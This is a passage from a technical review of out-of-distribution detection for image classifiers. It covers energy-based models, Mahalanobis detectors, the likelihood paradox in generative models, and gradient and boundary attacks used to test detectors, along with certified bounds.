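Besides the density term, the JEMs differ from the ordinary classifier in having no batch normalisation and being about two percentage points less accurate, though that difference in accuracy seems too small to explain a gap of 0.3 in AUROC. The JEMs' short sampling chains also give them only a rough density, so a better-trained JEM might detect more out-of-distribution inputs. Density could still be useful for detection, but the comparison makes it an unlikely reason for the ordinary classifier's success.

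In a second test, reported in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier images of house numbers with raw pixel values of 0 to 255, although the network expected values scaled to a much smaller range. They measured detection by AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve. With equally many images of each kind, guessing gives about 50%, and the lowest possible value is 1 − ln 2, or 30.69%. The classifier's energy scored exactly 30.69% in every run, so it ranked essentially every raw house number as more typical of the training data than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

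This happens because a ReLU network's logits grow along a ray. In the earlier example, the energy is about −61 at α = 200 and still falling, so the density score rises without limit. No density over an unbounded space can do that, because it could not integrate to one. But valid images lie inside a box, where any bounded energy defines a density, so this failure does not show how the score behaves on ordinary images.

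These results fit better with a simpler explanation, that the energy score works because of the features a classifier learns from labels. With T = 1, the score is close to the largest logit, which is high when an image strongly shows the features of some class. Photographs of objects outside the training classes often show those features only weakly.

### Labels, features and bottlenecks

Elflein and colleagues tested that idea by asking what makes an energy-based model good at detection. They trained models with Langevin sampling, as in JEM; with sliced score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density without sampling from the model; and with VERA, which replaces the sampling loop with a trained generator. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and two small tables of measurements.

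Averaged over all the tests, the three kinds of energy-based model beat the energy of an ordinary classifier by 36% to 63% in relative terms, but their differences from normalising flows were only +11.9%, +4.3% and −4.3%. The large advantage over the classifier comes mainly from tabular datasets and artificial inputs such as noise. On one tabular dataset, the classifier's energy scored 33% and the model trained with Langevin sampling scored 98%. At separating other natural images from CIFAR-10, all the methods were close to guessing. Averaging the published results over five image collections gives 56% for the classifier, 56% for the flow and 52% to 57% for the energy-based models.

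The same averages show what changed when Elflein and colleagues added labels in two ways. They either added a cross-entropy term, which turns the model into a JEM, or trained the energy-based model on the features of an ordinary classifier instead of on pixels.

| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Pixels, no labels | Pixels, with cross-entropy | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling | 57% | 49% | 84% |
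| Sliced score matching | 52% | 56% | 79% |
| VERA | 56% | 56% | 79% |

On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy term made little difference or worsened results, but it helped considerably on Fashion-MNIST and some of the tabular tests. Classifier features helped with all three training methods. Some caution is warranted because Elflein and colleagues used a small network and chose their models using validation images from CelebA and CIFAR-100, two of the five test collections. The gain from features is large enough to hold despite these limitations, and it also appears on the other three collections.

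Further experiments by Elflein and colleagues suggest why pixels are a poor starting point. They scored noise images of increasing smoothness with models trained on Fashion-MNIST. The model trained without labels gave smoother noise a higher density, while smoothness hardly affected the model trained with labels. They also added bottlenecks, layers that shrink the network's features to a fifth of their size and so force it to discard detail. On CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of natural images by 15% to 20% without using labels. Both results fit the view that much of what an energy-based model learns from pixels is local texture that most images share.

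Averaged over all datasets, adding the cross-entropy term, which trains the model on labels, improved detection of natural OOD inputs by about 30% but worsened detection of noise, constant images and other artificial inputs by about 12%. As Elflein and colleagues gave the term more weight, the model's density began to grow with distance from the data, as an ordinary classifier's does. The weight that best helps a JEM separate clothing from handwritten digits may therefore be a poor choice for rejecting noise.

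### Gaussians fitted to features

Modelling features does not require an energy-based model. The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns an already trained network into a simple generative classifier. It takes the feature vector h that the network computes for an image and assumes that each class k produces features from a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Apart from a constant, the log density of h within class k is then

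−½ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ).

The matrix expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class centre, and the detector rejects an image if its distance from the nearest class centre is too large.

Multiplying out the distance gives a term, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, that a softmax lacks. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares classes. The remaining expression is linear in h, like a network's last layer. Because the cancelled term grows as h moves away from the origin in any direction, it strongly affects the decision to reject an input, even though it doesn't affect the label.

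Liu and colleagues included the detector in their comparison, using features from the second-to-last layer. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10 network: energy | CIFAR-10 network: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 network: energy | CIFAR-100 network: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 52.8% | 15.0% | 79.4% | 39.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 35.6% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 57.5% |
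| Scenes (Places365) | 40.1% | 68.6% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 8.3% | 39.2% | 35.3% | 91.2% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 27.6% | 42.6% | 79.5% | 21.2% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 33.7% | 44.2% | 81.0% | 26.1% |
| Average | 33.0% | 37.1% | 73.6% | 54.0% |

The method that does better on average can do much worse on a particular collection. The two LSUN sets contain scene photographs from the same collection, cropped in one set and resized in the other. On the CIFAR-100 network, energy accepts 35% of the cropped images and 79% of the resized ones, while the Mahalanobis detector accepts 91% and 21%. These detectors evidently respond to how an image was prepared as well as to what it shows, so a benchmark with more resized collections would favour the Mahalanobis detector, while more cropped collections would favour energy. The Mahalanobis detector also has settings to tune, sometimes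 using extra data, whereas the plain energy score has none.

### Rankings change with the training recipe

Most of these comparisons use one network per dataset, but the choice of network matters almost as much as the choice of OOD images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors, including the energy score and the Mahalanobis detector, on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They used eight OOD collections, ranging from object classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits.

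The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector did alone. A detector that ranks first on one network can therefore be mediocre on another with the same architecture and training images.

More accurate networks were not reliably better at detection. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Most networks in that range were adversarially trained, meaning they learned from inputs perturbed to make the current model fail, which lowers accuracy somewhat. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to heavy regularisation, such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. Heavy regularisation compresses the network's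 features and narrows the range of its largest logits, so familiar and foreign images overlap more. This should hurt the energy score in particular, because that score stays so close to the largest logit.

SCALE, which adjusts a network's internal activations and is usually paired with an energy score, had the best average rank. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares feature statistics across many layers, ranked second. SCALE did best on networks trained with the standard recipe, which researchers usually use when developing such methods, but its results varied widely on other networks. GRAM's performance fell by only 1.7% on average when the training recipe changed. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or testing separately on the network in question.

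They also checked whether detectors merely pick out images that the classifier gets wrong. Confidence partly does, since it separated OOD images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.91 but from misclassified ones with only 0.68. GRAM scored 0.90 in both cases. An operator who rejects on confidence will therefore turn away many difficult in-distribution images along with the OOD ones.

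None of the 56 networks was a JEM or any other generative classifier, so the study doesn't show how a trained density compares with current detectors. The JEM results above all come from CIFAR-10 and similarly small images, except for Elflein and colleagues' results on two tabular datasets. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* extends JEMs to 29 tabular datasets and mentions OOD detection as one motivation, but it ranks models by two scores that measure prediction and generation, not OOD detection.

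## Why do generative models assign high likelihood to images they were not trained on?

After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, Glow assigns a higher density p(x) to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs in more than 90% of pairs, and other generative models fail in the same way. Papers on these models usually call p(x) the image's likelihood, and they call this failure the likelihood paradox. A system that rejects low-density inputs would accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

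Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Glow, PixelCNN (which predicts each pixel from the ones before it) and a variational autoencoder. The table gives their results for Glow in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images | One constant image | Random noise |
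|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) | 0.339 (black) | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 15.773 |

The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test photographs is 1.075 bits per value. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house number has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical photograph. PixelCNN and the autoencoder failed on the same two pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher density than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and, by a smaller margin, both CIFAR datasets a higher density than ImageNet images.

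Swapping the training and test datasets removes the effect. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, and one trained on digits gives clothing a lower density than digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several technical causes. A few outliers were not responsible, because the densities of the house numbers were higher as a whole. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed it. In a flow, log p(x) is the log density of the noise z that the image maps to, plus the log of the factor by which the mapping expands volume around the image. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, and the volume term was much higher. However, a version of Glow with the same expansion factor for every image still assigned higher density to house numbers.

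### Density is not probability

Although the models give house numbers a high density, they never generate them. Both facts can be true because probability is density times volume. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2) log 2π,

and the squared length ‖x‖² of a typical sample is close to d. With d = 3,072, the origin is ½ × 3,072 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) more likely than a typical sample, a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. But almost every sample lies about 55 units away, as noted earlier, and the chance that one lands within even half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

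The log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average. A density can therefore be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. In information theory, the typical set is the set of inputs whose log density is close to the average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes as an explanation that house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, in a region of higher density.

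The 2018 analysis suggests how they might get there. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) by a quadratic around the average image, which is roughly the same for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. For the constant-expansion Glow, the average log density of house numbers then exceeds that of photographs by

(1/2σ²) × [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²].

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and each α depends on the model's weights for one colour channel. The values 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds that of the house-number images. The α terms are squared, so the result can't be negative, whatever the weights. House-number images vary less around the same average, so they lie closer to the centre. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, which matches the asymmetry. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey also raised the density the model assigned to real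 images, as the formula predicts. Averaging two unrelated photographs also reduces pixel variance.

But pixel variance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested images of one random colour and images in which every pixel was random. Individual pixels have the same mean and variance in both sets, and that variance is higher than CIFAR-10's. Yet the single-colour images had the highest average density of all the datasets tested, and the noise had the lowest. The two sets differ in how neighbouring pixels relate, which the variance formula does not account for.

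### Testing for typical density

If foreign images can have too high a density, a detector should reject unusual values in both directions. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M images and rejects the whole batch if

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. To set ε, the method draws many batches from held-out in-distribution images and picks a threshold that rejects about 1% of them. The table shows how often the test rejected foreign batches when the model was a Glow.

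| Trained on | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Typeface letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging cancels the variation between images. But a classifier usually has to judge one image at a time, and real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all in-distribution or all out-of-distribution. Serrà and colleagues applied a similar two-sided rule to single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers but only 0.458 on faces, slightly worse than guessing.

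The test also cannot detect foreign images whose densities match those of the training images. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave typeface letters nearly the same densities as clothing, and the test rejected about 1% of letter batches at every batch size in the table. For a Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average log density closer to the training average than new faces did, so larger batches would not help.

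### Simple images are easy to compress

Serrà and colleagues noticed that generative models assign higher density to visually simpler images. In one experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The density rose at every step, although none of the images resembled a photograph.

To measure simplicity, they compressed each image losslessly and divided the file size in bits by the number of pixel values. Across their 12 datasets, the correlation between this measure, L(x), and log density was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Ranking images by file size alone gave an AUROC of about 0.08 for house numbers, the same as ranking them by a trained model's density.

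Their correction subtracts the file size from the model's own cost in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x).

A higher S means that the image is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Glow averages 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph. Suppose the general-purpose compressor uses 3.0 and 5.5 bits. The house number has the higher density, but its S is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, while the photograph's is 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0. The photograph's S is lower because Glow saves more bits over the compressor on the photograph, which is the kind of image it was trained on.

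The AUROCs below are for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. PixelCNN++ is an improved version of PixelCNN.

| Foreign images | Glow: density | Glow: S | PixelCNN++: density | PixelCNN++: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
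| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works very well on simple images but much less well on photographs about as complex as CIFAR-10's. With PixelCNN++, it barely beats guessing on CIFAR-100 and lowers the score for ImageNet photographs, although both share some classes with CIFAR-10. Some of Glow's improvement may come from memorising training images, because the comparison uses training photographs as the familiar set, and S separates even CIFAR-10's own test photographs from them with an AUROC of 0.618.

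The choice of compressor can determine how well S detects out-of-distribution images, although Serrà and colleagues describe S as parameter-free. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC against images of digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

S is a likelihood ratio, because a compressor implies a density of its own in which short files are likely. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a second generative model in place of the compressor and score an image by

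log p(x) − log p_background(x).

"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" attributes these high likelihoods to background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. The method divides an image's likelihood under the original model by its likelihood under a background model, which is trained on randomly corrupted images where the objects are damaged but much of the background survives. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The reported AUROCs are 0.997 for Fashion-MNIST clothing against MNIST digits and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers. Serrà and colleagues point out that the method depends on this cancellation and adds two settings to tune.

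### What a flow learns about pixels

Compressibility describes which images score high, and the internal workings of flows help explain why. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers of Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP. Each layer leaves some of the pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

new value = (x + t) × exp(s).

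A small network computes t and s from the unchanged pixels. The log density gains s for every transformed pixel, but it loses ½ × (new value)² if that value goes directly into the Gaussian noise. A large s keeps the new value small only if −t predicts x well. If the prediction is off by 0.2, the best choice of s contributes a net gain of about 1.1 nats. If it is off by 0.02, the net gain is 3.4 nats. A tenfold gain in accuracy therefore adds 2.3 nats per pixel value, whatever the picture shows.

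The usual checkerboard arrangement puts the unchanged pixels directly next to the ones the layer predicts. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image, and in a flat background they are nearly identical. A RealNVP trained only on images of clothing therefore predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well.

Kirichenko and colleagues then removed this shortcut by making each layer predict the top half of an image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but the next two predicted almost perfectly, even on digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This encoding also worked on images unlike the training set.

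Adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction network made such copying harder, as did using a masking pattern that sends information through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. Either change alone gave clothing a higher average density than digits. With either change, a model trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

Training the flow on features helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 1,792 features. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers reached AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 against house numbers, below the 0.91 to 0.93 achieved in earlier tests using an ordinary classifier's confidence.

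### High density in a thin region

Local statistics explain why a flow might give digits a high density, but not why it never generates them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change slightly and stay in the model's high-density region. Simple images have few of these directions, so the region around them is thin and contains very little probability despite its high density.

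Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one is spread out by σ in two directions and by a tiny ε in the third, like a sheet of paper. The other has a small weight δ and is spread out by σ in one direction and by ε in the other two, like a thread. At the centres, the thread is denser than the sheet when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, the thread is ten times as dense, although only one sample in a million comes from it.

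The same arithmetic applies to images. Glow needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers when it is trained on them. If that model were mixed with the CIFAR-10 Glow at a weight of one in a billion, the mixture would practically never generate a house number. The small weight would add at most 30 bits per house-number image, or 0.01 bits per dimension, so house numbers would need at most 2.07 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for photographs. The weight could fall to about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ before both needed the same number of bits.

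This account also explains why the paradox does not occur when the foreign images are more complex than the training images. More complex images occupy a larger volume, so the model would have to generate them if it assigned them high density, and it does not.

Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if both its density and its estimated local dimension are high. To estimate this dimension with a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to raise its density. These directions point back towards the high-density region, so the number of independent ones estimates how many directions lead out of it. They subtract this number from the number of pixel values to get the local dimension. The method matches or beats earlier detectors that use the same generative models, but it helps less when out-of-distribution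 images are similar to the training images in both density and local dimension.

### Density depends on the coordinates

All these accounts treat the density of pixel values as a meaningful quantity and ask why a model gets it wrong or why a detector misreads it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question that starting point. An image can be stored in many equivalent ways, and its density differs between them. If an invertible function f changes the representation, then

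density of f(x) = density of x / |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the determinant is the factor by which f stretches space around x.

For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 with density 2(1 − x), so darker values have higher density. A brightness of 0.04 has density 1.92, and a brightness of 0.36 has density 1.28. If we store the square root of brightness instead, much as many cameras do, the same two values become 0.2 and 0.6, with densities of 0.77 and 1.54. The ranking reverses, although the pixels and their probabilities are the same and both density functions are correct.

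Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. It can even give every input the same density, in which case a typicality test accepts everything. Even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance, for any chosen inlier and outlier in two or more dimensions, some transformation swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged.

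A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the same stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. But it requires a background distribution, which is in effect a guess about what out-of-distribution inputs look like. An ordinary density threshold also relies on such a guess, since it is equivalent to thresholding a ratio with a uniform background.

### Is the model or the method at fault?

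The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that pixel density must fail on house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that attributes the failure to the models instead. That work assumes that the familiar and foreign distributions never overlap, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and any higher value would be an error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise gives every image a positive density, and that real anomalies may have a small but non-zero probability.

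If one in a billion images from the real source is a house number, the high density that the mixture of two Glow models assigns to house numbers is correct, and the error is in the density threshold. If the source never produces house numbers, the error is in the model, but it affects only a billionth of the model's probability.

Maximum-likelihood training barely penalizes a model for assigning high density to foreign images. Moving a billionth of the probability onto house numbers lowers the average log density of training images by about a billionth of a nat. Kirichenko and colleagues prove a stronger result: for any bounded density and any finite set of other images, there is another density that has the same values on all the training images and is arbitrarily high on the other images. Their flows could separate two datasets when trained to lower the density of one, but that requires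 knowing the foreign images in advance.

This makes it doubtful that better density models will be better detectors. Li and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the method, trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on faces and found no strong link between how well a flow modelled faces and how well it rejected CIFAR-10 photographs. However, Serrà and colleagues found that S, a ratio that corrects for complexity, tended to improve with larger Glow models, so a better model may still help when the score includes this correction.

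Recent evidence suggests that the networks themselves are biased toward simple images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) compares several architectures and training methods and finds the same order across them, with simpler images given higher density, even in models trained on a single image. The order also appears in models trained on only the 10% of images to which an earlier model had given the lowest density. The variance of the training data can't easily explain this, because training on these mostly complex images should have produced a different order.

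The bias may be weaker outside images. On the tabular datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, flows assigned higher likelihood to familiar data than to unfamiliar data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this difference between tabular and image data.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) uses information that a density threshold ignores. It compares each input with a stored bank of familiar images and perturbs the input more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of out-of-distribution inputs. The correction still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored images and little on the information the flow gets from the image.

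Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, study the noise that a continuous flow produces from an image. For out-of-distribution images, this noise is atypical in ways that its likelihood does not reflect, and they use a statistical test to detect such patterns in the noise from a single image. Kirichenko and colleagues had seen a related effect in RealNVP, where the outlines of out-of-distribution digits remained visible in the noise. Bomatter and colleagues report that their test controls the false alarm rate and does not favour simple images. Le Lan and Dinh's swapping argument still applies, so the test depends on the mapping that the flow happens to learn.

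## How is the worst input searched for, and what does a search prove?

The tests so far mostly used images collected or generated in advance, so a score can do well simply because the collection lacks inputs that would fool it. A worst-case confidence search builds such an input by starting from an image that belongs to no class and repeatedly adjusting it to make the classifier as confident as possible. Searches of this kind produced the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues and the altered noise of Hein and colleagues.

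### The optimisation problem

The search tries to find

maximum of max p(y|x) over all x in A,

where A is the allowed region. This can be the set of all valid images or a small neighbourhood of one OOD image. No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so researchers approximate it step by step:

1. Pick a starting image in A, usually noise or an OOD photograph.
2. Compute an objective, usually log p(t|x) for a target class t, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
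3. Move the pixels a short way along the gradient, or move each pixel by the same small amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If the image has left A, project it back to the nearest point in A.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until confidence passes the rejection threshold, and keep the best image found on the way.
6. Restart from other images and with other target classes, and keep the highest confidence overall.

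The logarithm in step 2 matters when the search starts from an image to which the network assigns a very low probability of class t. If p(t|x) is 0.0001, a small increase δ in the logit for t raises the probability by about 0.0001δ but its logarithm by about δ, so a search on the raw probability would hardly move at first. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses logits for a related reason. A loss built on probabilities varies by several orders of magnitude during a search, so no fixed weight balances it against the other terms in the objective.

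### Gradient ascent from noise

The least restricted version starts from noise and allows every valid image:

maximise log p(t|x) over x in [0, 1]ᵈ,

where d is the number of pixel values. If the result still looks like nonsense, it is a distal adversarial, a confidently labelled input far from any real example.

High confidence at the end of such a search can be correct, because the allowed region also contains every real photograph. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, accept the result if the classifier stays unsure or if the search turns the noise into something that resembles the target class.

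They tested this on three published CIFAR-10 networks of the same Wide-ResNet design, one trained normally and two adversarially trained on real photographs with perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They started from Gaussian noise and took 100 steps of size 0.01 towards each of the ten classes. All three networks reached 100% confidence for every class, on images that still looked like noise. The closest to an acceptable result was some extra blue near the corners of the "ship" images from the two adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training had made those networks more robust close to real photographs, but it did not stop them from assigning high confidence to noise.

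Galloway and colleagues then ran the search on a much smaller network with three convolutional layers, trained with adversarial examples and a strong penalty on large weights. The search ended with the network's confidence between 28.6% and 53.6%, and they considered the images plausible members of their classes. However, this network classified only 56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 32 percentage points below the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet they compared it with.

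The low confidence is also hard to interpret. If the small network is more than 53.6% confident in some real photograph, the search missed the maximum, because that photograph was in the allowed region. If it is never that confident in a photograph, it is no more confident in real images than in the search's results, and a confidence threshold cannot separate them. The argument would then depend on whether the results resemble real classes, which is a matter of the viewer's judgement. Grathwohl and colleagues' JEM images with visible car features raise the same difficulty.

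### Searching near a foreign image

A search can avoid most of this judgement by staying so close to an OOD image that the result must still be OOD. For an OOD image x, the problem becomes

maximise log max p(y|x̂) over x̂, with |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x̂ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

This region is called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, although it is a cube. Projecting onto it only requires clipping each pixel. With ε = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and rises by 0.004 per step goes to 0.504, then 0.508, and then stops at 0.510. A pixel that starts at 0.995 stops at 1, the maximum pixel value. Repeated sign steps with this clipping are called projected gradient descent (PGD), even when the aim is to raise the objective.

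*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used a version with automatically chosen step sizes, 500 steps and five random restarts per image. The radius was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 networks, a change that is hardly visible, and 0.3 for MNIST networks. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but became overconfident after the search changed the pixels by at most 0.01.

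A result for a small ball around the chimpanzee photograph applies only to that photograph and its near-copies, whereas the search from noise can in principle end at any valid image. The two searches therefore test for different failures, and a classifier can pass one test and fail the other.

### Searching without gradients

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's final decision. It starts from an input that already meets the attacker's criterion and moves it towards a chosen original image o:

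minimise ‖x′ − o‖² over x′, subject to c(x′) = 1,

where c(x′) is 1 if x′ meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The usual criterion is a wrong label, but Brendel and colleagues note that a confidence threshold works as well. For a rejection rule, o could be an OOD image and c(x′) = 1 could mean that the system accepts x′ and labels it. The search could then start from a real photograph.

In each round, the attack first moves x′ by a small random step that keeps it at the same distance from o. If the new image still meets the criterion, the attack takes a small step towards o and checks again. It undoes either step if the resulting image fails the criterion.

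The attack sets the size of its sideways moves according to how often they succeed. A smooth boundary looks flat up close, so about half of random sideways moves land on the accepted side. A much lower rate means that the moves are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts the step towards o in a similar way and stops when that step has shrunk to almost nothing.

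The attack returns the distance from o to the accepted image it finds, rather than a confidence. If that distance is within ε, the ε-ball around o contains a failure. If it is larger, a closer accepted image may still exist.

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, where the goal was to cause a wrong label, the boundary attack found perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient methods. Its median squared change per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the two strongest gradient attacks in the comparison. But the boundary attack may need hundreds of thousands of updates to reach a good result, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

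### Attacking the density threshold too

None of these objectives includes a density score unless the criterion c does. A system that rejects low-density inputs could therefore stop every image that a confidence search finds and still be easy to defeat with an adaptive attack, which targets both the rejection rule and the label.

Suppose the system accepts x only if −log p(x) ≤ T. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, added the penalty

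max{0, −log p(x′) − T}

to an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The whole problem is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + max{0, −log p(x′) − T}],

where c is now a weight, and ℓ(x′) is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. The attack stops lowering ℓ once the target leads by a chosen margin. With T = 4 bits per dimension, an image at 4.3 incurs a penalty of 0.3, and an image at 3.9 incurs none. The penalty thus pushes the image only as far as the threshold and then leaves the search free to work on the label and the distance.

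The same penalty fits a search from noise:

maximise log p(t|x) − λ · max{0, −log p(x) − T},

with a weight λ. For a JEM, the energy E(x) can replace −log p(x), with the threshold shifted by the constant log Z.

The penalty goes back to Carlini and Wagner's attack on a detector that estimated density from a network's last hidden layer. They first ran the ordinary attack, then started a second search from its result, with the penalty included. On MNIST, the second search got past the detector, but the average distance from the original digit rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing the change. On CIFAR-10, the penalty was unnecessary because in 80% of cases the ordinary adversarial example already had a higher estimated density than the photograph it came from.

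A different way to include the detector is to treat rejection as one more class. If D(x) is positive when the detector rejects x, Carlini and Wagner give the extra class the logit

(D(x) + 1) × (largest logit of the classifier).

This logit exceeds every other logit exactly when D(x) is positive, provided the classifier's largest logit is also positive. Any attack that can target a chosen class can then be run on the combined model, and if it succeeds, the image has passed both tests.

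Fetaya and colleagues adapted the boundary attack by adding a "non-image" class for inputs that fail the density threshold. The threshold rejected all of the usual random starting images, so they started from real images of the target class. On their CIFAR-10 flow classifiers, this attack succeeded every time, while the gradient attack with the density penalty succeeded on at most 6% of images. Reporting only the gradient attack would have made the same classifiers look almost secure.

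### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A successful search proves that the network fails, because it produces an image and anyone with the network can check its confidence on that image. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because the highest confidence it found is only a lower bound on the highest confidence in the region.

An upper bound needs a different method. A certified bound comes from a calculation that covers all inputs in the region at once, for instance by tracking the range of values that each layer can produce. For any region A,

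confidence found by search ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound.

Suppose that a search in the ball around one OOD image finds a confidence of 0.35, and a certificate gives 0.60. What follows depends on the rejection threshold:

| Reject if confidence is at or below | What the two numbers establish |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | The system accepts at least one image in the ball |
| 0.50 | Neither result settles the question |
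| 0.70 | The system rejects every image in the ball |

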